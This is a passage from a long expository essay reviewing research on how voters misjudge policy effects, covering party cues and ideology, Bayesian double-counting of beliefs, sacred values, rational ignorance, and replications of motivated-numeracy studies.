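The last reform also removes the tax and offers a larger prize than the one before it, so the 70% result doesn't come from the prize alone. It leaves players no worse off than before if both cooperate or both defect, so even someone who looked only at direct effects would have little reason to oppose it. The experiment can't show how much each change added to support.

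Ghidoni and colleagues also found that many participants overestimated how much others would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though they had just played five rounds of it. Across the three reforms, nearly two thirds of those who voted to keep the prisoner's dilemma were too optimistic about it and too pessimistic about the reform.

Some countries use a priority rule for organ donation, moving registered donors up the waiting list if they need an organ themselves. Someone who thinks few others will register has a strong reason to register, since they would move ahead of almost everyone. Such a rule works only if officials can see who has cooperated, which is easy with a donor register but harder with, say, saving water at home.

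Voters who underestimate how other people will respond to a reform may still fully understand it themselves. Ghidoni and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Nunnari and colleagues in which support for efficient reforms rose with people's own cognitive ability and with their confidence that other citizens would understand the reform and adjust to it.

### Losing track of what accumulates

People also misjudge totals that build up over time. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, showed people a graph of how many customers entered and left a shop each minute. Nearly everyone could say when the most people entered. Fewer than half could say when the shop was fullest, which is when the number leaving each minute overtakes the number entering. Many chose the moment when entries exceeded exits by the most, although the shop kept filling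 after that.

They were using the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a total rises and falls with whatever flows into it. Voters can make the same mistake about public debt when they hear that the deficit is down and conclude that the debt is down too. If a government owes $1,000 billion and runs deficits of $100 billion, $80 billion and $60 billion over the next three years, the deficit falls each year, but the debt grows to $1,240 billion.

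Cronin and colleagues found that difficulty with graphs, unfamiliar subjects, low motivation and limited mental capacity did not explain the errors. Their participants were well educated, and the task had only two flows and one total, so a small working memory is a poor explanation. People seem to lack the right concept, as chess novices do, and to use a simpler one that often works.

### Does explaining the mechanism help?

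Teaching people a concept or link missing from their causal map might help. In a medical example from Ambuehl and colleagues, people often overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, because they ignore how rare the disease is. They are less likely to make this mistake when told that harmless cysts can also cause a positive result.

McMahon and colleagues tested whether teaching improves people's models of the economy. They randomly assigned 1,094 participants to four groups. One read a text explaining how supply and demand affect prices, why the Federal Reserve changes interest rates, and how higher rates reduce spending and so slow inflation. Another watched a video with nearly the same script. A third read a Federal Reserve statement with explanations added, and a control group read about the Federal Reserve's general duties.

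In the three groups that received explanations, the share who correctly predicted how interest rates affect inflation rose from 48% to 65%. Some of this gain came from practice with the questions, since the control group also improved slightly. The text and the video each raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points more than the control group's reading did, and the annotated statement raised it by about 6 points more, a difference that could be due to chance.

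Much of the improvement lasted. Twenty weeks later, 65% of the people who had seen the video still gave the right answer, up from 47% at the start. The control group had also improved by then, from 51% to 59%, perhaps because the survey prompted some people to look up the subject. The video's remaining advantage was about 9 points, but the evidence for it is weaker because a third of the participants had dropped out.

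It is less clear how much of the mechanism people learned. After the teaching, the share of explanations that mentioned demand rose only from 53% to 57%, a much smaller change than in the predictions. Some people may have remembered only that higher rates mean lower inflation. That rule is correct and useful, but it wouldn't help them work out the effects of a different policy. The text also improved predictions about government spending and taxes by 15 points compared with the control group, which suggests some broader learning.

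The teaching did not help people understand real announcements. McMahon and colleagues showed participants past Federal Reserve statements with the decision removed and asked whether the bank had raised interest rates, cut them or left them alone. Only about 25% answered correctly, fewer than would have by guessing, and none of the explanations raised that share. This may be partly because of how the statements are written. The researchers say the Federal Reserve's internal drafts use almost identical wording whichever decision it makes.

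## Party labels and ideologies as ready-made categories

Someone who can't work out what a policy will do can often find out which party supports it. Party labels, and words such as "liberal" and "conservative", give voters ready-made categories. The economist Anthony Downs explained their appeal in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Most voters have little reason to study every issue, because it takes time and one vote hardly ever decides an election. They can save effort by comparing the parties' ideologies, meaning their general pictures of a good society, instead of their positions on each issue. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters* credits Downs with the view that voters don't need detailed information to act as if they were informed.

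### How one word can predict many positions

Suppose two equally large parties take opposite sides on ten yes-or-no issues, and on each issue 90% of each party's politicians take their party's side. The ten issues allow 1,024 combinations of positions, but someone who knows only a politician's party will guess nine out of ten positions correctly on average. If politicians depart from the party line independently of one another and from issue to issue, someone who knows only one of a politician's positions can guess any other with 82% accuracy. If only 60% of each party's politicians took their party's side, knowing the party would give 60% accuracy and knowing one position would give 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

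The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called this predictability "constraint". He argued that a person can learn a great deal about a bill from the word "conservative", including who proposed it and who will resist it, but only if the person knows which views go with the word and if the politicians involved really do hold those views together.

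Logic alone rarely makes views go together. Converse gives the example of the Shakers, a religious community that required plain dress and celibacy. Visitors who knew the Amish expected the Shakers to dislike new technology too, but the Shakers prized it and invented an early washing machine. In Converse's account, a very small number of people combine ideas into a system, and others learn the ideas as a package. Learning which ideas go together is easier than learning why. Someone who doesn't know why can repeat the party's position on a familiar issue, but will find it harder to guess the position on a new one.

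Even political elites may not have reasoned their way to their whole set of views. Coppock and Green (2022) found that views go together among the elites they studied, but that changing one view does not shift the others. Their experiment suggests that people may be more likely to scold elites for inconsistent positions, which could explain why elites' views go together.

### How many citizens think this way

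In interviews from 1956, a national sample of Americans discussed the parties and candidates in their own words. Converse sorted the respondents by the broadest idea each one used.

| Level | What people based their judgements on | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ideologues | An abstract scale, such as liberal to conservative | 2.5% |
| Near-ideologues | Such a scale, but used in passing or with doubtful understanding | 9% |
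| Group interest | Help or harm to groups such as farmers or workers | 42% |
| Nature of the times | War, peace, prosperity or a single policy | 24% |
| No issue content | Party loyalty, a candidate's personality or nothing much | 22.5% |

More people recognised the words than used them. When interviewers returned in 1960 and asked which party was more conservative and what that meant, 37% could give no meaning and 17% gave a broad one. Nearly half of the best answers said only that one party spent money and the other saved it, and for people with that understanding, the word "conservative" summarises very little.

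To check whether these people had organised views but couldn't put them into words, Converse compared the public with candidates for Congress in 1958. He used a measure of association that is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. It averaged 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public for pairs of domestic issues, and 0.39 among the candidates and 0.11 among the public for issues and party preference. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for working men, but also felt strongly that the government should leave electric power and housing to private business.

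These figures describe the 1950s, when the American parties were less divided than they are now. *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems* (Wattenberg, 2019) reports that belief systems have changed dramatically since researchers last applied Converse's levels in 2000, with a rise in "concept ideologues" and "policy wonks". Converse's percentages are therefore a poor guide to today's voters, but his two conditions still determine how much voters can learn from a label.

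### One line through Congress

The second condition largely holds among American legislators. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed a method that places every member of Congress on a line. For each vote, it finds a dividing point and predicts that members on one side will vote yes and members on the other will vote no. A computer searches for the positions that best fit the voting record.

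Suppose five members stand on the line in the order A, B, C, D, E. If A, B and C vote for a housing bill and D and E vote against it, one dividing point predicts all five votes. If A rejects the bill as too weak and E rejects it as too strong while the rest support it, no dividing point can predict more than four of the votes.

Hanson's essay *Policy Tug-O-War* cites Poole and Rosenthal for the finding that one dimension explains 85% of the variation in congressional votes. Such figures are usually the share of individual votes that the dimension predicts correctly. In an early test, Poole and Rosenthal correctly predicted 79% of votes in the House of Representatives in 1957–58 and 80 to 83% in the Senate from 1979 to 1982.

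The figure is less impressive than it sounds because many votes are lopsided. If 65% of members vote with the winning side on average, someone who always guesses the winning side will be right 65% of the time without knowing anything about ideology. Raising accuracy to 85% removes 20 of the 35 errors in every 100 guesses, or 57%.

The line's meaning also changes. According to *About the project* on Voteview, the site that publishes these scores, the main dimension has run from liberal to conservative for most of American history. In some periods, a second dimension captures divisions within the parties over issues such as slavery, currency and civil rights.

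Legislators' votes can fall along a single dimension even when the effects of the policies do not. Party leaders influence which bills reach a vote, and members can only vote yes or no on those bills. A label could correctly predict that a legislator will support both rent stabilisation and vouchers because both are government intervention, but it would not predict the policies' effects on Manhattan rents, which are very different in the New York model.

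### The case that cues are enough

In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing measures to reform car insurance, and party labels offered little help. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters on whether they knew what the measures would do and what position the insurance industry took. Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted much like relatively well-informed ones.

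The industry opposed Proposition 103. Among poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position, support was within 1 percentage point of support among well-informed voters who also knew it. Poorly informed voters who didn't know it differed from the same well-informed group by 49 points. Across all five measures, the first gap never exceeded 2.5 points, while the second ranged from 8 to 49.

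Lupia's knowledge test was lenient, since people could earn points by leaving wrong answers blank. If they instead lose points for wrong answers, the first gap grows to 3 to 8 points and the second ranges from 11 to 36, so the pattern is weaker but still present. However, people who knew the industry's position may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they followed the campaign. The test also covered what each measure contained but not how it would affect premiums, so even the "well-informed" voters may have misjudged the effects.

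Lupia's slides *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), based on his book with Mathew McCubbins, explain when a voter should follow someone else's advice. In the basic model, a speaker tells the voter whether a proposal is better or worse than the alternative. A knowledgeable speaker who shares the voter's interests tells the truth, and one with opposing interests lies.

Suppose the voter has no idea which option is better, and the speaker knows with probability *k* and shares the voter's interests with probability *c*. If an ignorant speaker's advice is right half the time, the overall probability that the advice is right is 0.5 + *k*(*c* − 0.5). The advice is worth following only if *k* is above zero and *c* is above one half. With *k* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.9, it is right 82% of the time. But if the voter has misjudged the speaker and *c* is really 0.3, it is right only 34% of the time,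 which is worse than tossing a coin.

Lupia's model also includes other reasons to trust a speaker, such as penalties for lying, a chance that someone will check the statement, or the visible effort or expense of making it. These can make a cue useful even when the speaker's interests are in doubt. For example, an industry that spends millions opposing a measure reveals something about what it expects the measure to do.

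Lupia also describes a survey experiment with 1,464 people. Some heard that a talk show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on prisons, and then gave their own opinion. Lupia concluded that people respond to a speaker they consider knowledgeable and usually agree with, and that a shared ideology matters only because it affects those perceptions.

### The case that they aren't

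In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Larry Bartels tested the optimistic view that cues make up for missing political knowledge, using the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. If the view were right, socially and demographically similar people should have voted alike however much they knew about politics. Bartels compared similar people who knew different amounts, and used the differences in their votes to estimate how each voter would have voted if "fully informed".

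On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been if the voter were fully informed. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels describes actual choices as about halfway between fully informed ones and coin tosses. For example, a voter who would support a candidate with 70% probability if fully informed might do so with 60% probability in practice.

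Many of these errors pointed in the same direction, so they did not fully cancel out across millions of people. Incumbent presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have among fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better. On average, election results differed by three points from what they would have been with fully informed voters, which is enough to change the winner of a close election.

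Bartels's results show that knowledge changes votes, but not that it always improves them. His estimates depend on treating the best-informed voters as a standard for everyone else. People who follow politics closely may also differ in ways that his comparison missed, and knowledge doesn't always make people accurate. Bartels notes that in 1988 most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. He adds that such errors are often most common among people who are generally well informed.

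Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, used a different standard. They ran mock presidential campaigns with 657 adults who were not in college. Headlines about invented candidates scrolled down a screen, and people clicked on those they wanted to read, missing others while they read. The computer recorded how often and how early each person looked up cues such as party, ideology and endorsements.

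A vote counted as correct if it went to the candidate who best matched the voter's own views. Lau and Redlawsk determined the best match from the voter's answers to an earlier questionnaire and the kinds of information the voter had looked up for at least two candidates.

In primary elections, people who knew a lot about politics were about 20 percentage points more likely to cast a correct vote if they relied heavily on cues, while those who knew little were almost 21 points less likely to. The researchers did not assign people to rely on cues, so some other difference between heavy and light users could explain part of these gaps. But the result fits Converse's first condition, since "Republican" is a useful cue only for someone who knows what Republicans tend to support.

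Experts can also make mistakes when the second condition fails. In one general election, some people faced an opposing-party candidate with typical moderate views. Others faced one whose average position was about the same, but who was very liberal on some issues and very conservative on others. The table shows how often experts voted correctly.

| Opposing candidate | Experts who used the party cue little | Experts who used it heavily |
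|---|---|---|
| Typical | 55% | 81% |
| Atypical | 77% | 58% |

The atypical candidate's average position did not indicate where the candidate stood on any particular issue, so experts who relied on the label missed positions they might have liked. The analysis included only 178 people. The advantage with a typical candidate could be due to chance, but the difference between the typical and atypical situations was statistically clear.

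People who receive party cues can still learn about policy. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) showed Americans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. They also told some participants that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often moved opinions more than the arguments did, but it did not noticeably weaken the arguments' effect.

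People can also start from a party label and take their policy views from it. Bartels describes research by Gabriel Lenz on the 2000 election, in which George W. Bush and Al Gore disagreed about partly privatising Social Security, the public pension system. By election day, voters' views on privatisation closely matched their choice of candidate, but few people had changed their vote because of the issue. Most had learned their preferred candidate's position and adopted it, so the match made voters look better informed than they were.

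### Smaller government, more spending

Many Americans support a broad political category but oppose specific policies that belong to it. In *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (1967), Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril found that about half the public gave conservative answers to general questions about government, while about two thirds gave liberal answers about particular programmes. Christopher Ellis and James Stimson, in *Ideology in America* (2012), found that this pattern had lasted for decades. In a 2023 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 60% of adults said the federal government spent too much, but majorities said it spent too little on education, health care and Social Security.

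Converse thought that people often hold a general principle and a conflicting view of a specific case because they don't realise the two are connected. He cites an experiment by William McGuire, who scattered logically related statements through a long questionnaire for students. When the students answered again a week later, their answers were significantly more consistent, although nobody had pointed out the connections. Some contradictions apparently last only until people think about both beliefs at around the same time.

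On another reading, the general and specific questions are about different things. If a government spends $100 billion on each of ten programmes, a voter can consistently want $5 billion more for eight of them and $30 billion less for the other two, which means more spending on most programmes but $20 billion less in total. But this would be hard to achieve in the United States, because popular programmes such as Social Security and Medicare make up much of the federal budget, while foreign aid, a favourite target for cuts, makes up only about 1%.

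People may also use these words to mean something else. "Smaller government" could mean fewer rules or less waste, and Ellis and Stimson argue that some people call themselves conservative because of their religion or way of life. In *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022) measured people's own policy views separately from their knowledge of what fellow liberals or conservatives expected them to believe. A substantial share of those with ideologically mixed views knew that their views differed from the expected ones, which they may simply disagree with.

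Both readings are probably right about some people. Someone can want smaller government and still support particular programmes without contradicting themselves. The better test is whether they want higher spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit all at once, which is impossible. Converse reports that Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes, even if that meant putting off important things. Their views might still be consistent if they wanted to put off things other than welfare, so a survey has to ask which programmes people would cut and which taxes they would raise.

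### Pulling the rope sideways

If people fit every proposal into a few familiar categories, they may overlook improvements that don't fit. In *Policy Tug-O-War*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines policy as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, one for each way it could vary. Public debate concentrates on a few of them, such as higher or lower taxes and more or less regulation. Hanson compares each of these debates to a tug-of-war between two teams. One more person pulling on the rope makes little difference and has little reason to think they know better than everyone on the other side. He advises people who want to improve policy to pull the rope sideways, by pushing for changes along other dimensions, where few will resist.

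On taxes, for example, he suggests looking for a better mix while keeping the overall rate and the share paid by the rich the same. Another sideways move is to replace a uniform pollution standard with a tax that reduces pollution by the same amount more cheaply. Someone who asks only whether the government should do more or less about pollution would miss this saving.

Hanson expects people to translate sideways proposals back into familiar terms. Voters may hear "pollution tax" as a call for higher taxes, even if the government would return all the money. People who can't tell which side a proposal favours may suspect its author of disloyalty to their own side.

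Hanson treats the single dimension in Congress as a product of the way people form coalitions, not of policy itself. He bases his claim that many neglected dimensions greatly affect welfare on his own examination of policy topics, which readers can't easily check. Votes in Congress are also a poor measure of neglect. Legislators and their staff may spend months on the details of a bill that then passes along party lines, and the final vote doesn't show that work.

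A more serious objection is that policy changes outside the main partisan dispute still create losers. If total revenue and the share paid by the rich stay the same, every dollar one taxpayer saves is a dollar another has to pay. Those who pay more may not resist at first because they haven't noticed, but they have as much reason to object as anyone in the main dispute. Mistakes in a proposal are also more likely to be missed if few people have studied it.

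## Judging a policy by the story or principle it stands for

Someone who hears "pollution tax" as one more attempt to raise taxes is judging the proposal by a larger dispute about taxes. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described this habit in a 2009 blog post, *Missing the Trees for the Forest*. In his opening example, the American government asked General Mills to stop making a health claim about its cereal Cheerios. According to Alexander, some political bloggers treated the request as part of a bureaucrats' conspiracy against business, and others treated it as a step towards mass murder.

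### A law as a symbol

Alexander starts from the premise that each case has its own answer. A law either does more good than harm or it doesn't, and an accused man either committed the crime or he didn't. A larger story, such as "corporations are greedy" or "governments strangle industry", does not settle the case, even if the story is true. Alexander concludes that people tend to judge the case badly because they often care more about the story and interpret complicated evidence in whatever way supports it.

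Alexander's main example is a law that would make businesses pollute less. A reasonable start would be to estimate what the pollution costs the population and what cutting it would cost businesses, and to pass the law if the benefit is larger. Instead, people on one side hear "pollution" and think of ruined forests, sweatshops and corporate greed. People on the other side hear "law" and think of governments stifling industry, and then of communism. If economists calculated that this law would do more harm than good, Alexander doubts that its supporters would give it up.

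Like Lippmann, Alexander relies on anecdotes. His claim that people tend to decide well when they consider an idea in isolation is also too hopeful. In Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment, students judged a simple tax that stood for no larger story or principle, and just over half still voted for the worse game.

A reader of the post objected that the pollution example assumes everyone wants the same thing. Suppose the law would cost a factory's owners $10 million and save its neighbours $6 million. The law fails Alexander's test, but the neighbours have a good reason to support it without any story about corporate greed.

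### Using a belief once and using it twice

Another reader replied that a narrative can serve as a prior probability, an estimate of how likely a policy is to work made before looking at its details. An economics textbook may show that an ideal pollution tax exists, but not how often regulators end up serving the companies they regulate. Someone who has watched many regulations fail has some evidence about whether the next one will work.

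Bayes' rule shows how much such a belief should count. Suppose a voter thinks, from the record of similar laws, that the odds are 3 to 1 that a pollution law will do more harm than good. A study then produces results that are 20 times as likely if the law does more good than if it does more harm. The odds of harm fall to 3 to 20, a chance of about 13%. But if the voter, because of a story about meddling governments, treats the results as only twice as likely if the law does more good, the odds fall only to 3 to 2, and the chance of harm is 60%.

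| What the voter uses | Chance that the law does more harm |
|---|---|
| The study alone, starting from even odds | 5% |
| The record of similar laws, then the study at full strength | 13% |
| The record, then the study as weakened by the story | 60% |
| The record alone | 75% |

A voter who ends up at 60% has used the category "regulation" twice, first to set the starting odds and then to decide how strong the evidence is. The first use is legitimate if similar laws have a poor record, but the second is an error because the starting odds already account for that record.

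Voters can have good reasons to discount a study. Suppose the voter knows that half the studies from this source are rigged to favour the law. An honest study would produce these results 80% of the time if the law did more good than harm and 4% of the time if it did more harm than good. A rigged study would always produce them. The overall chance of seeing these results is therefore 90% if the law does more good and 52% if it does more harm. Because the results are only about 1.7 times as likely if the law does more good, the voter should put the chance that it does more harm at about 63%.

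We therefore can't tell from someone's final belief whether they have made the error. Comparing supporters and opponents of the law is more informative. If they know the same facts about the study's source, they should give the study the same weight, even though they start from different odds.

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, show that limited memory is enough to make people use a belief twice, even if they have no wish to protect it. In their model, some evidence is clear and some could point either way. People interpret each unclear item according to what they currently believe, remember the interpretation, and forget that the item was unclear.

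In their example, two people see the same evidence in the same order. It includes three clear signs that a claim is true, one clear sign that it is false and three unclear signs. A clear sign is twice as likely to point the right way as the wrong way. The table shows how confident each person ends up that the claim is true.

| How they treat unclear signs | Person who starts at 75% | Person who starts at 25% |
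|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 92% | 57% |
| Read them in the light of current belief | 99% | 14% |

The unclear signs contain no information about the claim. If both people ignored these signs, they would move towards believing the claim. Instead, they interpret the signs and move in opposite directions. Fryer and colleagues prove that such people can become almost certain of opposite conclusions.

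They also ran an online experiment in which more than 600 people read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty, and rated which side each summary supported. Ratings from people with the most extreme opposing beliefs differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. More than half the participants moved further from the average belief on at least one topic, but about three quarters would have done so if everyone's beliefs had moved up or down at random. The difference in ratings is better evidence of double use, although some participants may have known things about the research that justified their readings.

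### When one case sets a rule for others

A case sometimes matters because it sets a precedent. A court ruling may bind later courts, and exempting one landlord may make it hard to refuse the next. Alexander answers this objection in a footnote, saying that such effects matter far less than people who invoke them claim. That may be true of most arguments about cereal, but how much a precedent matters depends on the case.

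Suppose a state is deciding whether to require one factory to install a filter, which would bring $2 million more in benefits than it costs. If it does, it may later impose the same rule on 100 other factories, at an average net loss of $1 million each. If the decision makes the wider rule 10 percentage points more likely, the expected loss is $10 million, and the state should not require the filter. If it makes the wider rule only 1 point more likely, the expected loss is $1 million, and the filter is worthwhile.

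People who oppose the filter because of "where it will lead" therefore need to estimate how much more likely it makes the wider rule and what that rule would do. A story about creeping regulation may be a reason to look for these estimates, but it can't replace them.

### Choosing on principle

People can also judge a policy without estimating its consequences. In *Why we live in alternate political realities*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman describes choosing by sacred values, which are absolute rules about what to do, as a special trick for simplifying policy decisions. In *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, he says these values are powerful because they remove trade-offs. For example, people who never drink don't have to decide whether they have had enough, while house buyers have to decide how much extra commuting a larger home is worth.

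Psychologists also call these protected values. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that they are rules about actions rather than consequences, so people who hold them would care little about quantity. Such a person might think it as wrong to wipe out one species as to wipe out ten. The evidence is mixed. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin reproduced this insensitivity with one way of measuring preferences but not with another. In other experiments, people were less likely to treat a value as absolute when the violation was small or unlikely, although they said that size made no difference.

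Ignoring consequences isn't always a mistake. Someone who opposes torture even when it would save lives may understand the consequences and still hold that some acts are wrong. This is a respectable position in moral philosophy, and no study of what torture achieves could refute it. Sloman himself thinks that being a good citizen requires some sacred values, such as not harming others.

Treating a policy as sacred is a mistake, however, when the only reason for it was its consequences. Sloman, for example, supports making manufacturers produce only electric cars because he wants to limit climate change, and says he has come to value this so much that he no longer considers other material consequences. If another policy would cut emissions twice as much at the same cost, anyone who supports electric cars for the sake of the climate would have a reason to switch, but they will miss it if they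 have stopped looking at results.

Principles can also mislead people about facts. Someone who opposes a handgun ban as a violation of rights needn't believe it would increase crime, and the principle is no evidence that it would. A principle may also fit several policies. Sloman points out that "equal opportunity" could mean that schools admit pupils purely on merit, or that every child gets the same education in the first place.

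People with sacred values seem to value the principle itself, not just the effort it saves. If saving effort were their only reason, a big enough reward should persuade them to start weighing trade-offs. Sloman describes research by the anthropologist Scott Atran in which offers of money to cooperate with the other side made both Palestinians and Jews more outraged and more willing to use violence. Symbolic gestures, such as an apology, made people more willing to consider the other side's demands. In another study, the political scientist Timothy Ryan offered Americans extra money if they let researchers donate to a lobby group they opposed, and relatively few people with strong moral convictions accepted.

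### Ignorance, comfort and loyalty

Economists have suggested that many people have no reason to think about policy in detail, whereas the argument from limited capacity implies that they would if they could. Downs used this idea, now called rational ignorance, to explain why voters rely on party cues. Suppose a policy is worth $1,000 to a voter whose vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether it passes. Voting the right way is then worth a hundredth of a cent, too little to justify spending an evening studying the policy.

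This calculation assumes a selfish voter. If the policy is worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, voting the right way has an expected value of $10,000 to the country. A voter who cared about strangers even 1% as much as about themselves would value that vote at about $100.

Rational ignorance also doesn't explain why people who know little about a policy can feel strongly about it, since someone who merely hadn't bothered to learn should be unsure and easy to persuade. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan explains this with what he calls rational irrationality. He argues that some beliefs are pleasant to hold, perhaps because they flatter people or fit their friends' opinions, and that people relax their standards of reasoning when their mistakes do them almost no harm. If a comforting story about a policy gives the selfish voter one cent's worth of pleasure,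 it is worth a hundred times more to them than voting correctly.

Caplan's theory predicts that many voters will make the same mistakes because the same ideas appeal to them, whereas mistakes that came from ignorance alone might be random. But shared mistakes don't prove that people have a motive for them, since everyone who averages two kinds of city together makes the same error, even if they badly want the right answer.

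Hanson puts more weight on loyalty. In *You Don't Rule The World*, he observes that people like to say what they would do if they ruled the world but rarely discuss which compromises are feasible. He infers that political talk is mainly a way to express values and show loyalty, and that someone who discusses compromise risks looking like a traitor. A lack of understanding might explain why people ignore practical obstacles, but he argues that it doesn't explain why they also ignore political obstacles, which they usually say they understand.

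A reader of Hanson's post replied that some communities admire compromise, and that practical details may be too hard to work out. The second point is more damaging, because people can follow which party is winning without being able to judge which of many possible deals would pass.

Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky argue that people may vote to express a view, as a fan cheers for a team, without holding the mistaken beliefs Caplan describes.

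### Are better reasoners more divided?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that disputes over risks such as climate change arise because people protect their standing in groups that matter to them, not because their reasoning is limited. One person's mistaken belief has no effect on the climate, but someone who disagrees with friends and colleagues can lose their trust. Good reasoners have the same incentive and are better at finding arguments for their group's view. The Cultural Cognition Project, which presents Kahan's research, reports consistently finding greater polarisation on such issues among people with more scientific knowledge and numerical skill.

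Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this with 1,111 American adults. Participants first took a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each then saw a table of invented results and said what it showed. For some, the table was about whether a cream improved skin rashes. For others, it was about whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives these figures for one version of the problem:

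| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants didn't see the last column. They might compare 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, and conclude that bans go with rising crime, but the percentages show the opposite. In another version, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer.

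59% of participants got the problem wrong. More numerate people did better on the skin cream version whatever their politics, but on the handgun ban version they did better mainly when the right answer suited their side. Among less numerate people, those whose views the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose views the data contradicted. Among more numerate people, the gap was 45 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been quite small.

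Kahan and colleagues think numerate people looked past the tempting answer only when it threatened their side. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical critique, questions how this would happen. The same pattern could arise even if people didn't care about their side. A student who calculates that a car travels at 4,000 miles an hour checks the working, but might not check a wrong answer of 40. Similarly, someone who firmly believes that gun bans reduce crime may look again at a table that seems to show the opposite.

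Later studies have mostly failed to find that numeracy widens the gap. Sloman and Cristina Ballarini made an early attempt to replicate the result. In emails published by Gelman (2018), Kahan objected that their sample differed too much from his for the study to count as a replication, and one of the pair agreed that they could have had more participants and more conservatives.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, answered that objection with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans. They used the original numbers and five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics, but numeracy helped equally whether or not it did. For gun control, the political gap was 19 points among less numerate people and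 2 points among the more numerate. This is the reverse of Kahan's pattern, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. They also list earlier independent replication attempts, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results.

Research on COVID-19 is divided too. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes a survey of 1,267 Americans in five waves between February and July 2020. People of higher ability may have been more polarized because they knew more about what their party's leaders were saying. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Democrats and Republicans answered questions about the tables almost equally well.

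Kahan's original result therefore looks like a poor reason to reject limited capacity as an explanation. The smaller political gap is harder to dismiss because it was still about 8 points after Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what people already believed about the topic, so some motive may well be involved.

### Telling limits from motives

Researchers can separate the two explanations better by varying a problem's difficulty or the reward for solving it than by comparing people of different ability.

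| Change | If capacity is the cause | If motive is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Make the problem easier | Bias shrinks | Bias remains |
| Pay for right answers | Little changes when people lack the skill | Bias shrinks if the payment outweighs the motive |

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, tested whether help with a calculation reduces political bias in how people interpret data. Participants interpreted a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for extremism, then saw it again with help. Instructions for doing the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but giving participants the percentages reduced it substantially.

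This supports the limited-capacity explanation, but motivated reasoning may also depend on the problem being hard. People can easily favour one reading of four confusing numbers, but it is much harder for them to persuade themselves that 75% is more than 84%. Gustafsson and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which the bias shrank only a little when the numbers were clearer but percentages were not given.

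The effect of payment has varied by task. In two experiments with factual questions about politics, paying for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 55% in one and 60% in the other. When the researchers also paid people to admit that they didn't know, the gap was about 80% smaller than without payment. Many people had apparently been cheering for their side or guessing in its favour. However, PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* describes later research on actively disputed facts, which found that some of the disagreement is sincere.

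Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, offered payment for the harder task of interpreting a table. They asked 3,050 Americans whether invented data linked mask mandates to more or fewer cases, and offered some of them $1 for the right answer. About 42% answered correctly with or without the offer, fewer than if they had guessed. The offer of a dollar can persuade people to report a fact they already know, but it doesn't help them if they don't know how to compare ratios. A larger sum might have made people try harder.

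Researchers could test loyalty more cleanly by keeping the problem and the payment the same and changing only who sees the answer. If people interpret a table more favourably to their side in front of political allies than in private, the difficulty of the problem can't be the reason. Researchers could also pay people to learn instead of to answer, as Stagnaro (2025) did with facts about gun control in *Factual Knowledge can reduce Attitude Polarization*. The facts could bring attitudes closer together, which suggests that at least part of the division came from what people didn't know.

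Another warning sign is a belief that shifts in a direction its holder could have predicted. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that standard Bayesian reasoning rules this out. If a voter is 75% sure that regulation does harm and knows that tomorrow's news will make them 85% sure, they should be 85% sure today. A voter who reads every unclear report as further proof of harm will drift in this predictable way. The drift shows that something is wrong with how the voter updates, but not what causes it. The voter may want to have been right about regulation all along, or may remember the conclusion but forget the doubts about it.

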